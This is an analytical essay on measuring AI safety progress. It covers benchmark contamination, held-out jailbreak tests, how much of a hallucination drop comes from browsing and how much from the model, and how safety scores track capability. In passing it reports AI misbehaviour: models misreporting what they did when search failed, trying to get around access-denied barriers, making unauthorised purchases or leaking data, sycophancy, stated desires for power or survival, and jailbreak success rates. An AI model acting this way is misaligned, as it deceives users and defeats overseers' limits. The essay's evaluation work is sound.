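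Testers can reword the questions and see whether accuracy drops. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found the largest drops in law and ethics, at 19.8 percentage points each. Part of a drop may occur because the new wording is harder or less clear. A small drop doesn't rule out memorisation on a factual test, since a model that learned an answer from a leaked key may still give it when the wording changes. When the model answers from a supplied document, testers can run a stronger check by changing the facts in the document so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. *LastingBench* (2025) used this kind of rewriting on reading tests after finding widespread memorisation in them.

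Questions written after a model's training cutoff can't have leaked into its training data. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cyberattack skills, OpenAI built a new test "due to contamination concerns", using 20 software flaws disclosed more recently. On the new test, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

This method suits factual tests less well, because a model without web access can't know about events after its cutoff. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked models to pick out fabricated citations, and most tended to reject genuine papers published after their cutoff. More errors on recent questions therefore don't show that the older questions leaked. Writing new questions about old facts avoids this problem.

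A test of behaviour can be new even if it doesn't ask about new facts. After Astra had finished training, OpenAI built a test in which a model runs into a barrier, such as an access-denied error, while doing office work. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. Astra can't have trained on this test, though it may have trained on similar situations.

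### Comparing public questions with private ones

When a public test has a matched set of unpublished questions, the gap between a model's scores on the two gives a rough measure of contamination. *NitiBench+* cites a case in which several families of models did up to 13 percent worse on the unpublished counterpart of a public arithmetic test.

To judge a fall over time, we need results from an old and a new model on both sets:

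| Invented error rates | Old model | New model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions | 30% | 12% | 18 points |
| Matched private questions | 28% | 18% | 10 points |

Errors fell by 8 points more on the public questions, so 8 of the 18 points are specific to the public set. This difference-in-differences calculation assumes that any difference in difficulty between the two sets is the same for the old and the new model. The subtraction removes a constant difference, like the 2 points between the sets for the old model. But if the public set contained more questions on software, for example, and the new model had improved most in software, some of the 8 points would be real progress.

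The estimate also misses some contamination. If the old model had already seen the public questions, the 8 points would measure only the increase since then. Training data that resembles the test questions could lower errors on both sets, so the other 10 points may also include test-specific gains. Angulo and colleagues make the more general point that a private test set prevents leaks of the questions themselves but none of the other kinds of contamination they identify.

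The number of questions matters too. With 600 public questions and 5,400 private ones, the standard error of the 8-point estimate is about 2.4 points. With 100 public questions, it would be more than 5 points, and the gap could be due to chance.

A gap in a single model is harder to interpret. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Most models did better on the public half, by up to 9.6 points, while one did 0.8 points worse. An easier public half would produce a gap in nearly every model. But the gap averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's, and a difference in difficulty alone doesn't readily explain that. *MCP-Atlas* treats the pattern as a reason for closer auditing, not as evidence of contamination.

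AA-Omniscience is well suited to this comparison. Jackson and colleagues published 600 of the original 6,000 questions, chosen so that models' results on them closely matched their results on the full set. Anyone can run a newer model on those 600 and compare the result with the model's published score on the same version of the test.

The small public share also limits how much a leak could have raised scores. If Claude Fable 5.1 had memorised all 600 public answers, its 67% accuracy on the full set would imply about 63% on the private questions. Unless the private questions leaked too, leaks could therefore account for at most about 4 points of the 31-point rise in accuracy since Claude 4.1 Opus.

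Private test sets can leak when their organisers build them from public data. In the hidden part of HALLMARK, 109 of the 244 false citations are altered versions of papers that appear as genuine entries in its public data. A model that had memorised the public entries would have an advantage on the hidden ones.

### Training against the attacks in the test

This problem also affects safety tests. Developers train models to resist jailbreaks using examples of attacks. If the test uses the same attacks, or new ones from the same source, a high refusal rate may show only that the model has learned to refuse attacks from that source.

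*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten safety filters, which are separate models that classify prompts as harmful or harmless. The test had 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate filter overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Every filter was less accurate on the new prompts, by at least 6.5 percentage points.

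Some of these drops come from the mix of harmless and harmful prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a filter that lets nearly everything through will score much higher on the public set. This explains nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop, since Young's totals imply that it caught roughly a fifth to a quarter of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard did catch a smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new set, at most 36% compared with about 90% in the public set, by the same calculation. Young cautions that this doesn't prove contamination, because the new prompts differ in kind from the public ones and may be harder.

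The static jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra guards against this problem. Attacker models generated the prompts, and half of those in each category came from a held-out attacker, one that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI's system card gives only the combined refusal rates, but we can use these to calculate a minimum rate for the held-out half. In the cyber category, Astra refused 91.5% of all prompts, so it refused at least 83% of the held-out ones, even if all its failures were among them (100 − 2 × 8.5).

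| Category | Sol, all prompts | Astra, all prompts | Sol, held-out half | Astra, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | at most 11.6% | at least 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | at most 20.6% | at least 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | at most 43.2% | at least 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | at most 96.6% | at least 96.6% |
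| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | at most 100% | at least 83.0% |

In the first three categories, Astra must have done far better than Sol against the held-out attacker. In the other two, the combined figures don't guarantee that Astra improved on Sol against that attacker, although only a very lopsided split between the two halves would leave no improvement. Separate scores for the two halves would settle this.

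The size of the gain is less informative, because OpenAI had the attackers target earlier GPT models. That choice partly explains Sol's low scores, and other tests built from older models' failures have the same problem. The held-out attacker might also resemble the ones used in training. OpenAI's second jailbreak test, in which attackers adapt over several turns, addresses this concern. OpenAI describes those attackers as held out and "quite different" from the training ones, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

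A model can also resist jailbreaks by refusing more requests of every kind. OpenAI suspects that this partly explains the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family. Broader refusals can't explain much of Astra's gain in biology, because Astra avoided needless refusals on 97.8% of harmless biology requests, compared with 98.9% for Sol.

Resistance to one held-out attacker doesn't guarantee resistance to another. When OpenAI searched for new kinds of jailbreak against Astra and its safeguards together, it found some that worked and added protections against them. The held-out results make it unlikely that Astra merely learned to recognise the attackers it trained on, but they don't separate the effect of robustness training from the effects of the other changes between Sol and Astra.

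## Separating web search from changes in the model

A company can connect an existing model to a search engine without retraining it, and its chatbot may then make far fewer false claims. Someone comparing the chatbot before and after could mistake this for an improvement in the model. On SimpleQA, OpenAI found that GPT-4o answered 44% of the questions correctly without web access, and that gpt-5-thinking, the GPT-5 model that reasons before it answers, got 55%. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites scores with web search of 90% for a version of GPT-4o built for searching and 95.1% for gpt-5-thinking. Search added at least 40 points to each score, and the newer model's lead shrank from 11 points to about 5.

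### How browsing removes errors and adds new ones

Without browsing, a model has to answer from what it retained in training, and a rare fact, such as the birthplace of a minor politician, may have appeared in the training data only once or twice. Browsing lets it look for a page that gives the fact, and then it only has to read the page correctly. It can also answer questions about events after its training cutoff.

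Browsing also introduces errors. The page may be wrong, out of date, or about another person with the same name. The model may misread a good page, or cite it for a claim that the page doesn't support. Fan and colleagues give the example of a model that cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The test's creators required answers that do not change over time, so the claim is wrong, but a user who checks only that the paper exists will miss the error.

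The search tool can also fail. OpenAI gave its models tasks that needed browsing while the tool was broken. 61% of responses from o3, the reasoning model that preceded gpt-5-thinking, gave a misleading account of what the model had done or found, compared with 11% from gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had trained to admit such failures. A tester who compared the models only with a working browser, or only with no browser at all, would miss this improvement.

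A product's hallucination rate therefore depends partly on how often the model searches. When OpenAI asked o3 for biographies, 24.2% of its claims were wrong without browsing and 5.7% with it. Suppose a product built on o3 searches the web on 20% of such requests, and the company raises that share to 80%. If the answers are about equally long, the rate falls from 20.5% of claims to 9.4% with no change to the model.

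### Four results for two models

To separate the effect of browsing from that of model changes, a tester needs to run both the old and new models with browsing off and with it on. OpenAI published such results for o3 and gpt-5-thinking in two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The biography prompts in this evaluation come from FActScore, a public test.

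| FActScore, share of claims wrong | Browsing off | Browsing on | Fall due to browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% | 18.5 points |
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% | 2.7 points |
| Fall due to the new model | 20.5 points | 4.7 points | |

From these readings of the charts, o3 made 6.5 times as many errors as gpt-5-thinking without browsing and 5.7 times as many with it. This agrees with OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 in both settings.

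OpenAI graded every model with o3, which listed the factual claims in each response and then checked them on the web in batches of ten. Using one grader makes the four results comparable, but one that checks claims on the web may favour answers based on browsing. If a model copies a mistake from a web page and the grader finds the same page, the grader may mark the mistake as true. That would exaggerate the benefit of browsing by an unknown amount.

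### Dividing the credit

The error rate was 23.2 percentage points lower for gpt-5-thinking with browsing than for o3 without it. Browsing accounts for 18.5 of those points (80%) if we add it before changing the model, but only 2.7 (12%) if we add it afterward. The new model accounts for the remaining 4.7 points in the first case and 20.5 in the second.

The two accounts differ so much because browsing and the new model largely removed the same errors. Roughly 2.7 points of the reduction in error required browsing, and 4.7 required the new model. Either change alone would have produced the other 15.8 points of the reduction. This is a measured example of the joint credit problem described earlier.

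A common way to divide joint credit is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains of a group among its members. It averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. Two causes have only two orders:

browsing = ½ × (18.5 + 2.7) = 10.6 points

model = ½ × (20.5 + 4.7) = 12.6 points

The two values always add up to the total fall, and they don't depend on which cause is counted first. Here, the calculation assigns each cause half of the 15.8 points that either could have removed.

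We could also measure the fall as a ratio. Browsing divided o3's error rate by 4.2 and gpt-5-thinking's by 3.7. Switching from o3 to gpt-5-thinking divided the rate by 6.5 without browsing and 5.7 with it. Because these factors multiply, we take their logarithms before averaging over the two orders. Browsing then gets 43% of the credit and the model change 57%, compared with 46% and 54% when we measure the fall in percentage points.

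The order matters much less on this scale, where browsing's share is 45% if it comes first and 41% if it comes second. Saying that browsing removed about three-quarters of either model's errors describes the results better than any division of the credit. That fraction holds for these biographies but not for factual questions in general. On the two parts of LongFact, another public test that asks for detailed answers, browsing removed between 24% and 43% of each model's errors. Its Shapley shares there, calculated in percentage points, were 17% for questions about broad concepts and 24% for questions about specific people, places and things.

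The four results don't determine how to divide credit for errors that either change alone would have removed, so neither scale gives a uniquely correct split. Dividing the credit equally is a convention. Percentage points are more useful for measuring how many false claims users see, and ratios for predicting how browsing would affect another model.

For a particular group of users, we may not need to divide the credit between browsing and the model. ChatGPT has browsing on by default, so someone who already used o3 with browsing and then moved to gpt-5-thinking saw the rate fall from 5.7% to 1.0%. A developer whose software never browsed saw it fall from 24.2% to 3.7%. In both cases, the change of model explains the whole drop. Only customers who changed models and started browsing at the same time saw the full drop of 23.2 points, from 24.2% to 1.0%. Browsing can explain part of an industry-wide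 fall only to the extent that its use grew over the period.

"The model" includes every difference between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, including scale and all the changes in training. It also includes skill at browsing, since OpenAI trained GPT-5 to browse more effectively. The 12.6 points combine the effects of all these changes, so they can't be attributed to any single safety technique on this evidence.

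### Choosing the baseline

The fall looks much smaller when measured from an earlier model. GPT-4o, which came out before o3 and doesn't reason before answering, got 5.6% of its biography claims wrong without browsing, compared with 24.2% for o3 and 37.7% for the smaller reasoning model o4-mini. The error rate for gpt-5-thinking was 20.5 points lower than o3's but only 1.9 points lower than GPT-4o's. About nine-tenths of the improvement over o3 reversed a rise that had come with the earlier reasoning models.

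Starting from GPT-4o without browsing also changes how the credit is divided. If we change the model first and then add browsing, the model accounts for 1.9 points and browsing for 2.7, so browsing now has the larger share. We can't calculate the split with browsing added first because OpenAI's chart of results with browsing leaves out GPT-4o. GPT-4o's direct successor, gpt-5-main, made slightly more errors on this test (6.9%) than GPT-4o did, so OpenAI's non-reasoning models did not improve on it.

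LongFact shows a similar rise. Without browsing, GPT-4o got 0.9% of its claims wrong on questions about concepts and 1.1% on questions about specific people, places and things, while o3 got 5.9% and 7.9% wrong. Two other measures show no such rise for o3. On SimpleQA without web access, GPT-4o answered 52% of questions wrongly, o3 46% and gpt-5-thinking 40%. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, GPT-4o got 12.9% of its claims wrong, o3 12.7% and gpt-5-thinking 4.5%. Because all three models had browsing on, the fall of about 8 points from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is good evidence that the model itself improved. Shorter answers don't explain the fall, because gpt-5-thinking gave 7.2 correct claims per response, nearly as many as o3's 7.7.

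OpenAI's later releases may show the same pattern on a smaller scale. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives rates of 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 6.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, both with search on. Aigazine, a minor news site, gives slightly different figures from the system card for responses with at least one major error: 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. If these figures are right, half of the 3-point fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 reversed the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

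The rates that Techboyis (2025) gives, apparently for tests without browsing, instead fell at each release, from 16.8% to 12.7% to 10.9%. Whether GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 would then depend on whether the user had browsing on. Both sets of figures are second-hand, so they are weaker evidence than OpenAI's GPT-5 charts.

### Where search helps less

Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without search on HalluHard, the benchmark of long conversations introduced earlier. Outside coding, they counted a claim as hallucinated if the cited source was wrong or didn't support the claim, even if the claim was true. In coding, they counted responses that invented a package, function or similar detail.

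| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by about 30% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. With search, however, the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 Thinking on legal cases and for Opus 4.5 on coding. These rises could be due to chance, since each rate is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses, but search very probably helped much less there than it did elsewhere.

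On the research questions, web search greatly reduced reference errors in both models, but it reduced content errors much more in Opus 4.5. The share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims with a wrong or invented reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, and the share whose source didn't support the content fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus 4.5, these shares fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and from 83.9% to 29.5%. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 Thinking retrieved research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopaedic sources. Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the difference in content errors. If so, some of Opus 4.5's advantage came from choosing pages it could read.

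Search also changed which model had the lower average rate, from GPT-5.2 Thinking without search to Opus 4.5 with it. Anyone comparing two companies' safety techniques with search on for only one model could mistake the effect of search for a difference between the techniques.

These models date from late 2025, and current ones may be better at reading what they find in a search. The grader is a smaller worry because it agreed with people on 87.9% of judgements about content, compared with 92.5% agreement between the two people. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because the grader couldn't open the links Gemini returned.

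Such results can look incompatible with a company's own. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in each of five areas, including law. On HalluHard's legal questions, the same model with search had a rate of 35.6%. OpenAI used ordinary ChatGPT prompts and looked for factual errors, while Fan and colleagues used hard questions and required a supporting source for every claim. The effect of browsing can only be compared between tests that count the same thing.

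Comparing different sets of questions causes a similar problem. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search. These scores come from separate parts of the benchmark, so the 43-point difference does not measure the effect of search. Running the search questions again without search would give the missing comparison.

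### Instructions and reasoning effort

A tester can switch a company's standing instructions on and off in the same way. OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol as office assistants, each with and without a policy telling the model when to ask for the user's approval. OpenAI measured the share of tasks with an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak of private data.

| Unintended outcomes | Without the policy | With the policy |
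|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The rate fell by 15.8 points from Sol without the policy to Astra with it. The policy lowered Sol's rate by 10.8 points and Astra's by 0.4, so the Shapley value is 5.6 points for the policy and 10.2 for the model. A company could therefore get much of the improvement by adding such a policy to an old model, without new training.

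Instructions can also make a new model look worse. OpenAI asked models about images it had removed and measured how often they answered anyway. With strict instructions about the answer's format, such as "Only output an integer", the rate was 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 88.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. With looser instructions, the rates were 34.1% and 54%. The newer model did worse in both cases, but the strict format accounts for much of the difference in the first case.

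HalluHard also tests GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning on and off. Without search, GPT-5's average hallucination rate was 71.8% with reasoning off and 64.8% with it on. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 58.8% and 53.8%. The total fall was 18 percentage points, and the Shapley value attributes 6 of them to reasoning and 12 to the newer model.

More reasoning effort doesn't always reduce hallucinations. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level tested. A single comparison with reasoning on and off can therefore mislead, so testers should compare the models at several effort levels.

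OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra reports each model's best score at any effort, so its comparisons do not hold effort fixed. It gives hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an internal benchmark. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI briefly changed these rates to 2% and 9.4% on launch day. OpenAI told Forlini that results can vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. The apparent improvement is about threefold using the first pair of rates and nearly fivefold using the second.

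The benchmark probably doesn't measure factual errors either. OpenAI lists it under alignment. Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI writes that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. Web search would do little to prevent such misrepresentation.

OpenAI tested factual errors separately, on conversations in which users had reported a mistake, and Astra made substantially fewer than Sol. The gains were largest at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI doesn't specify in its description whether browsing was on, but the two models were nearly equal on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web (91.5% and 90.4%). Better searching therefore probably doesn't explain the gain, although Astra may have read the pages more accurately.

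### Running the comparison

The basic procedure is to run the old and new models on the same questions, with browsing off and on, and to grade all four sets of answers with the same grader. If effort and instructions also changed between releases, the tester should vary them too. Two settings for each of the four factors make 16 combinations, and the Shapley value averages each factor's effect over the 24 orders in which the factors can be changed. A tester who can't do all 16 runs can start with the four combinations of model and browsing and then vary effort and instructions one at a time, but this will miss some of the interactions between factors.

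Turning browsing on only allows the model to search, so the tester should record how often it searches. Otherwise a model that rarely searches will make browsing look useless. The tester should run the old and new models over the same few days, because the web changes, and block pages that contain the test's answers, like those that Wang and colleagues' medical agent found. An extra run with a broken search tool shows whether a model reports that it couldn't look something up.

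The grader needs the full text of cited pages and should not know which model or setting produced an answer. The grader should record whether each claim is true separately from whether the source supports it, since browsing can improve one much more than the other. The tester should repeat each run to measure chance variation.

The report should include all the results alongside any Shapley values, so that readers can choose the comparison that matches their own use. Outsiders can run these tests through a company's API, but they need to test the old model and save its answers before the company retires it.

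## Separating safety techniques from scale and general capability

Scale is harder to isolate than a feature like browsing, which a tester can turn off before running the same model again. To measure what scale contributed, a company would have to train another model with the new safety training but the old size, or the reverse. Pre-training is so expensive that this rarely makes commercial sense. Outsiders see only the finished releases, and each new one usually combines more computation, better data and new safety training.

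Comparing models trained with equal amounts of computation wouldn't solve the problem, because they can still differ greatly in general capability as developers learn to use computation more efficiently. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed computing budget, the newer data helped as much as using 12.0 times the computation would have, and the newer model designs and training settings helped as much as using 3.7 times the computation.

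Two more direct measures are pretraining loss, which shows how well a base model predicts text before any post-training, and capability scores, which combine a finished model's results on many tests.

### The jump in base models in 2026

A tester calculates the loss by looking up the probability that the model gave to each word or part of a word in a text, taking the negative natural logarithm of each, and averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct word a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

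In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). All were tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these losses for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a new model gave to the correct next word rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and 17% a year afterwards.

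Any safety technique that OpenAI introduced in 2026 therefore arrived along with much better base models, so directly comparing a 2025 release with one from late 2026 would mix the effect of the technique with the effect of the better base model.

The size of the jump is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the held-out text is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The cause is also disputed. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then succeeded while also applying two years of accumulated research. OpenAI's chart doesn't show training computation, so outsiders can't check how much of the jump came from scale. Whether it came from scale or research, safety improvements are hard to attribute to particular techniques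 because the base models improved while those techniques were changing.

The flat period before the jump is more helpful. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better. Hallucination rates changed a lot over those years. In the biography test described earlier, o3's error rate without browsing was over four times GPT-4o's, and gpt-5-thinking's was lower than both. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss. These swings are therefore unlikely to come from better or worse base models, and more likely to come from changes in post-training and reasoning.

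One weakness in this argument is that OpenAI measured loss on code, and a base model could learn more about people's lives without predicting code any better. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports that losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data correlated strongly across 19 openly available models, which somewhat reduces this concern.

### Which safety tests track capability

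In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to check whether a safety test mostly measures general capability. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They gathered the results of 26 chat models and 27 base models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They analysed the chat and base models separately.

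They first put the results in a table with one row per model and one column per test, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise a test with widely spread scores would count for more than the others. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most:

capability score of a model = sum over tests of (weight of test × model's rescaled result)

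Among chat models, this single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 tests. It ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ran the models on each safety test, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the results and the capability score. This correlation compares rankings, so it is 100% if the models rank in the same order on safety and capability, and −100% if the order is exactly reversed. They repeated the calculation with training computation in place of the capability score for the 21 chat models where they could obtain or estimate it. They treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

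| Safety test | A high result means that the model | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| AdvGLUE | copes with typos and distorted text | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoids stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
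| GCG | resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | doesn't repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5% | −91.1% |

We would expect TruthfulQA scores to rise across the industry as models become more capable, even without any new safety technique. Jailbreak resistance did not rise with capability in these models, so an improvement in it needs another explanation. Sycophancy worsened with capability, so a technique may have reduced it by more than the raw figures show. For example, if larger models alone would have raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 3 percentage points, but the rate fell by 5, other changes lowered it by 8.

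Scores on two halves of the same test can correlate differently with capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has questions whose text contains the answer and ambiguous questions, where the right response is that the text doesn't contain it. The correlation with capability was 76.8% for the questions with an answer and −37.3% for the ambiguous ones. More capable models were better at finding an answer but no better at recognising that there was none, and the second skill is closer to what abstention requires.

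The choice of formula matters as well. Researchers often use the Brier score to measure calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In the simplest case,

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

and lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always claims certainty is overconfident, but it scores 0.10. Across the chat models, better Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU. A measure that uses only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 20.1%. A company could therefore report a better Brier score as progress on overconfidence when its model had only learned more facts.

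### How far these correlations can be trusted

Capability and safety may be correlated because the companies with the most capable models also do the most safety training, not because capability itself improves safety. Base models allow a partial check because they haven't been through post-training. Their TruthfulQA results still had a 69.7% correlation with capability, so safety training can't be the only reason for the link. However, TruthfulQA accuracy rose more steeply with capability among chat models than among base models, so post-training may also have contributed.

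The number of models is also small. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the TruthfulQA correlation runs from about 60% to 92%, and the one for human-written jailbreaks from −64% to 11%. The true uncertainty is greater because several models come from the same families. The two correlations clearly differ, but the data don't establish that more capable models were easier to jailbreak.

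A high correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If 26 models scored between 60% and 61% on a safety test, in order of capability, the correlation would be 100% even though capability made almost no practical difference. Adjusting for scale requires the slope, or how much the result changes with each step in capability.

A test that tracks capability can still be useful for comparing two versions of one model, since both have the same base. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that people will limit the test to such comparisons. They argue that once a test becomes popular, companies are under pressure to report higher scores, whatever caused the improvement. They recommend that designers of new safety tests publish the correlation with capability alongside the test.

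Correlations can also change over time. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier work in which the largest pretrained models were the least truthful, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues found on TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues expected such changes, because a widely adopted technique can make a safety property start to improve with scale. The models they tested predate the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, so an analyst should recalculate the correlations before applying them to current releases.

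### Scale can change how well a technique works

Canale asked a different question from Ren and colleagues: how much corrective training does a model of a given size need to reach a fixed safety target? If the amount follows a power law,

training needed = *a* × *N*^α

where *N* is the model's size, *a* is a constant and α shows how fast the need grows. When the amount is in units of computation, an α below 1 means that the correction takes a shrinking share of the cost of a larger model. Canale published the analysis plan before seeing the results, which limits the scope for choosing a favourable method afterwards.

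The main experiment used Qwen2.5 base models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Models of every size were trained the same way, by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small add-on. For truthfulness, Canale trained the models on some categories of TruthfulQA, tested them on others, and counted the examples needed to reduce false answers to 10%. The model's MMLU score also had to stay within 2 points of its starting value, so that the correction didn't harm general ability.

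Each example costs computation in proportion to the model's size, so the exponent for the number of examples is α − 1. This gives the change in examples for a model ten times larger:

| Fault corrected | α for computation | Examples needed by a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | about 9% as many |
| Stated desire for power, wealth or survival | 0.48 | about 30% as many |
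| Sycophancy | 0.89 | about 78% as many |

The estimate for sycophancy was too uncertain for Canale to conclude that α is below 1. The result for false answers also needs care, because larger models made fewer errors before the training and so were closer to the target. When Canale set the target relative to each model's starting error, the advantage of size was much weaker.

Canale also reanalysed public data on small text classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. A classifier ten times larger needed about 38% as many training examples to reduce the attack success rate to 10%. The smaller classifiers were trained somewhat differently, which may explain part of the gap, and spam classifiers are very different from chatbots. But Canale's review includes a study of chat models with a similar result. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack successfully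 as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, while models without that training did not.

These results qualify the low correlations that Ren and colleagues found for jailbreaks. Scale may do little for jailbreak resistance by itself but still make robustness training more effective. If so, part of the gain from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra could come from the robustness training and a better base model acting together, and subtracting an effect of scale would not isolate the training's effect. A company could also get a better result by repeating last year's safety training on a larger model.

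It is unclear whether the savings continue in the largest models. In the Qwen experiment, α rose towards 1 at the larger sizes for both false answers and stated desires. Canale also proves that when a fault is a mixture of several kinds, each following its own power law, a line fitted to small models will underestimate how much training large models need.

### Knowledge grows with size, but caution may not

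Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy on AA-Omniscience, the test of short factual questions described earlier, rises with model size. The hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly, follows size poorly. Scale is therefore most likely to affect the accuracy part of a hallucination score. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had less than half GPT-5's accuracy, at 16%, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it was wrong on only 22% of all questions.

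If GPT-5 had abstained as readily as Haiku when it didn't know the answer, it would have been wrong on about 16% of questions instead of 49%. To get down to 16% through knowledge alone, with its hallucination rate unchanged, it would have had to answer about 80% of questions correctly.

Scale is a plausible explanation for an improvement that comes from more correct answers, like the one from Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1. It is a poor explanation for the improvement from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, where the newer model answered slightly fewer questions correctly and abstained far more often. As a first check, outsiders can measure how much of a fall in errors came from more correct answers and how much from more abstention, without knowing how the company trained the model.

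The split doesn't exactly match the division between scale and safety techniques. A company may clean its training data to reduce hallucinations, and cleaner data can raise accuracy. Scale might also improve calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Canale's review cites a study in which calibration improved with size, although Ren and colleagues found little connection between accuracy and calibration.

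### Subtracting the effect of scale

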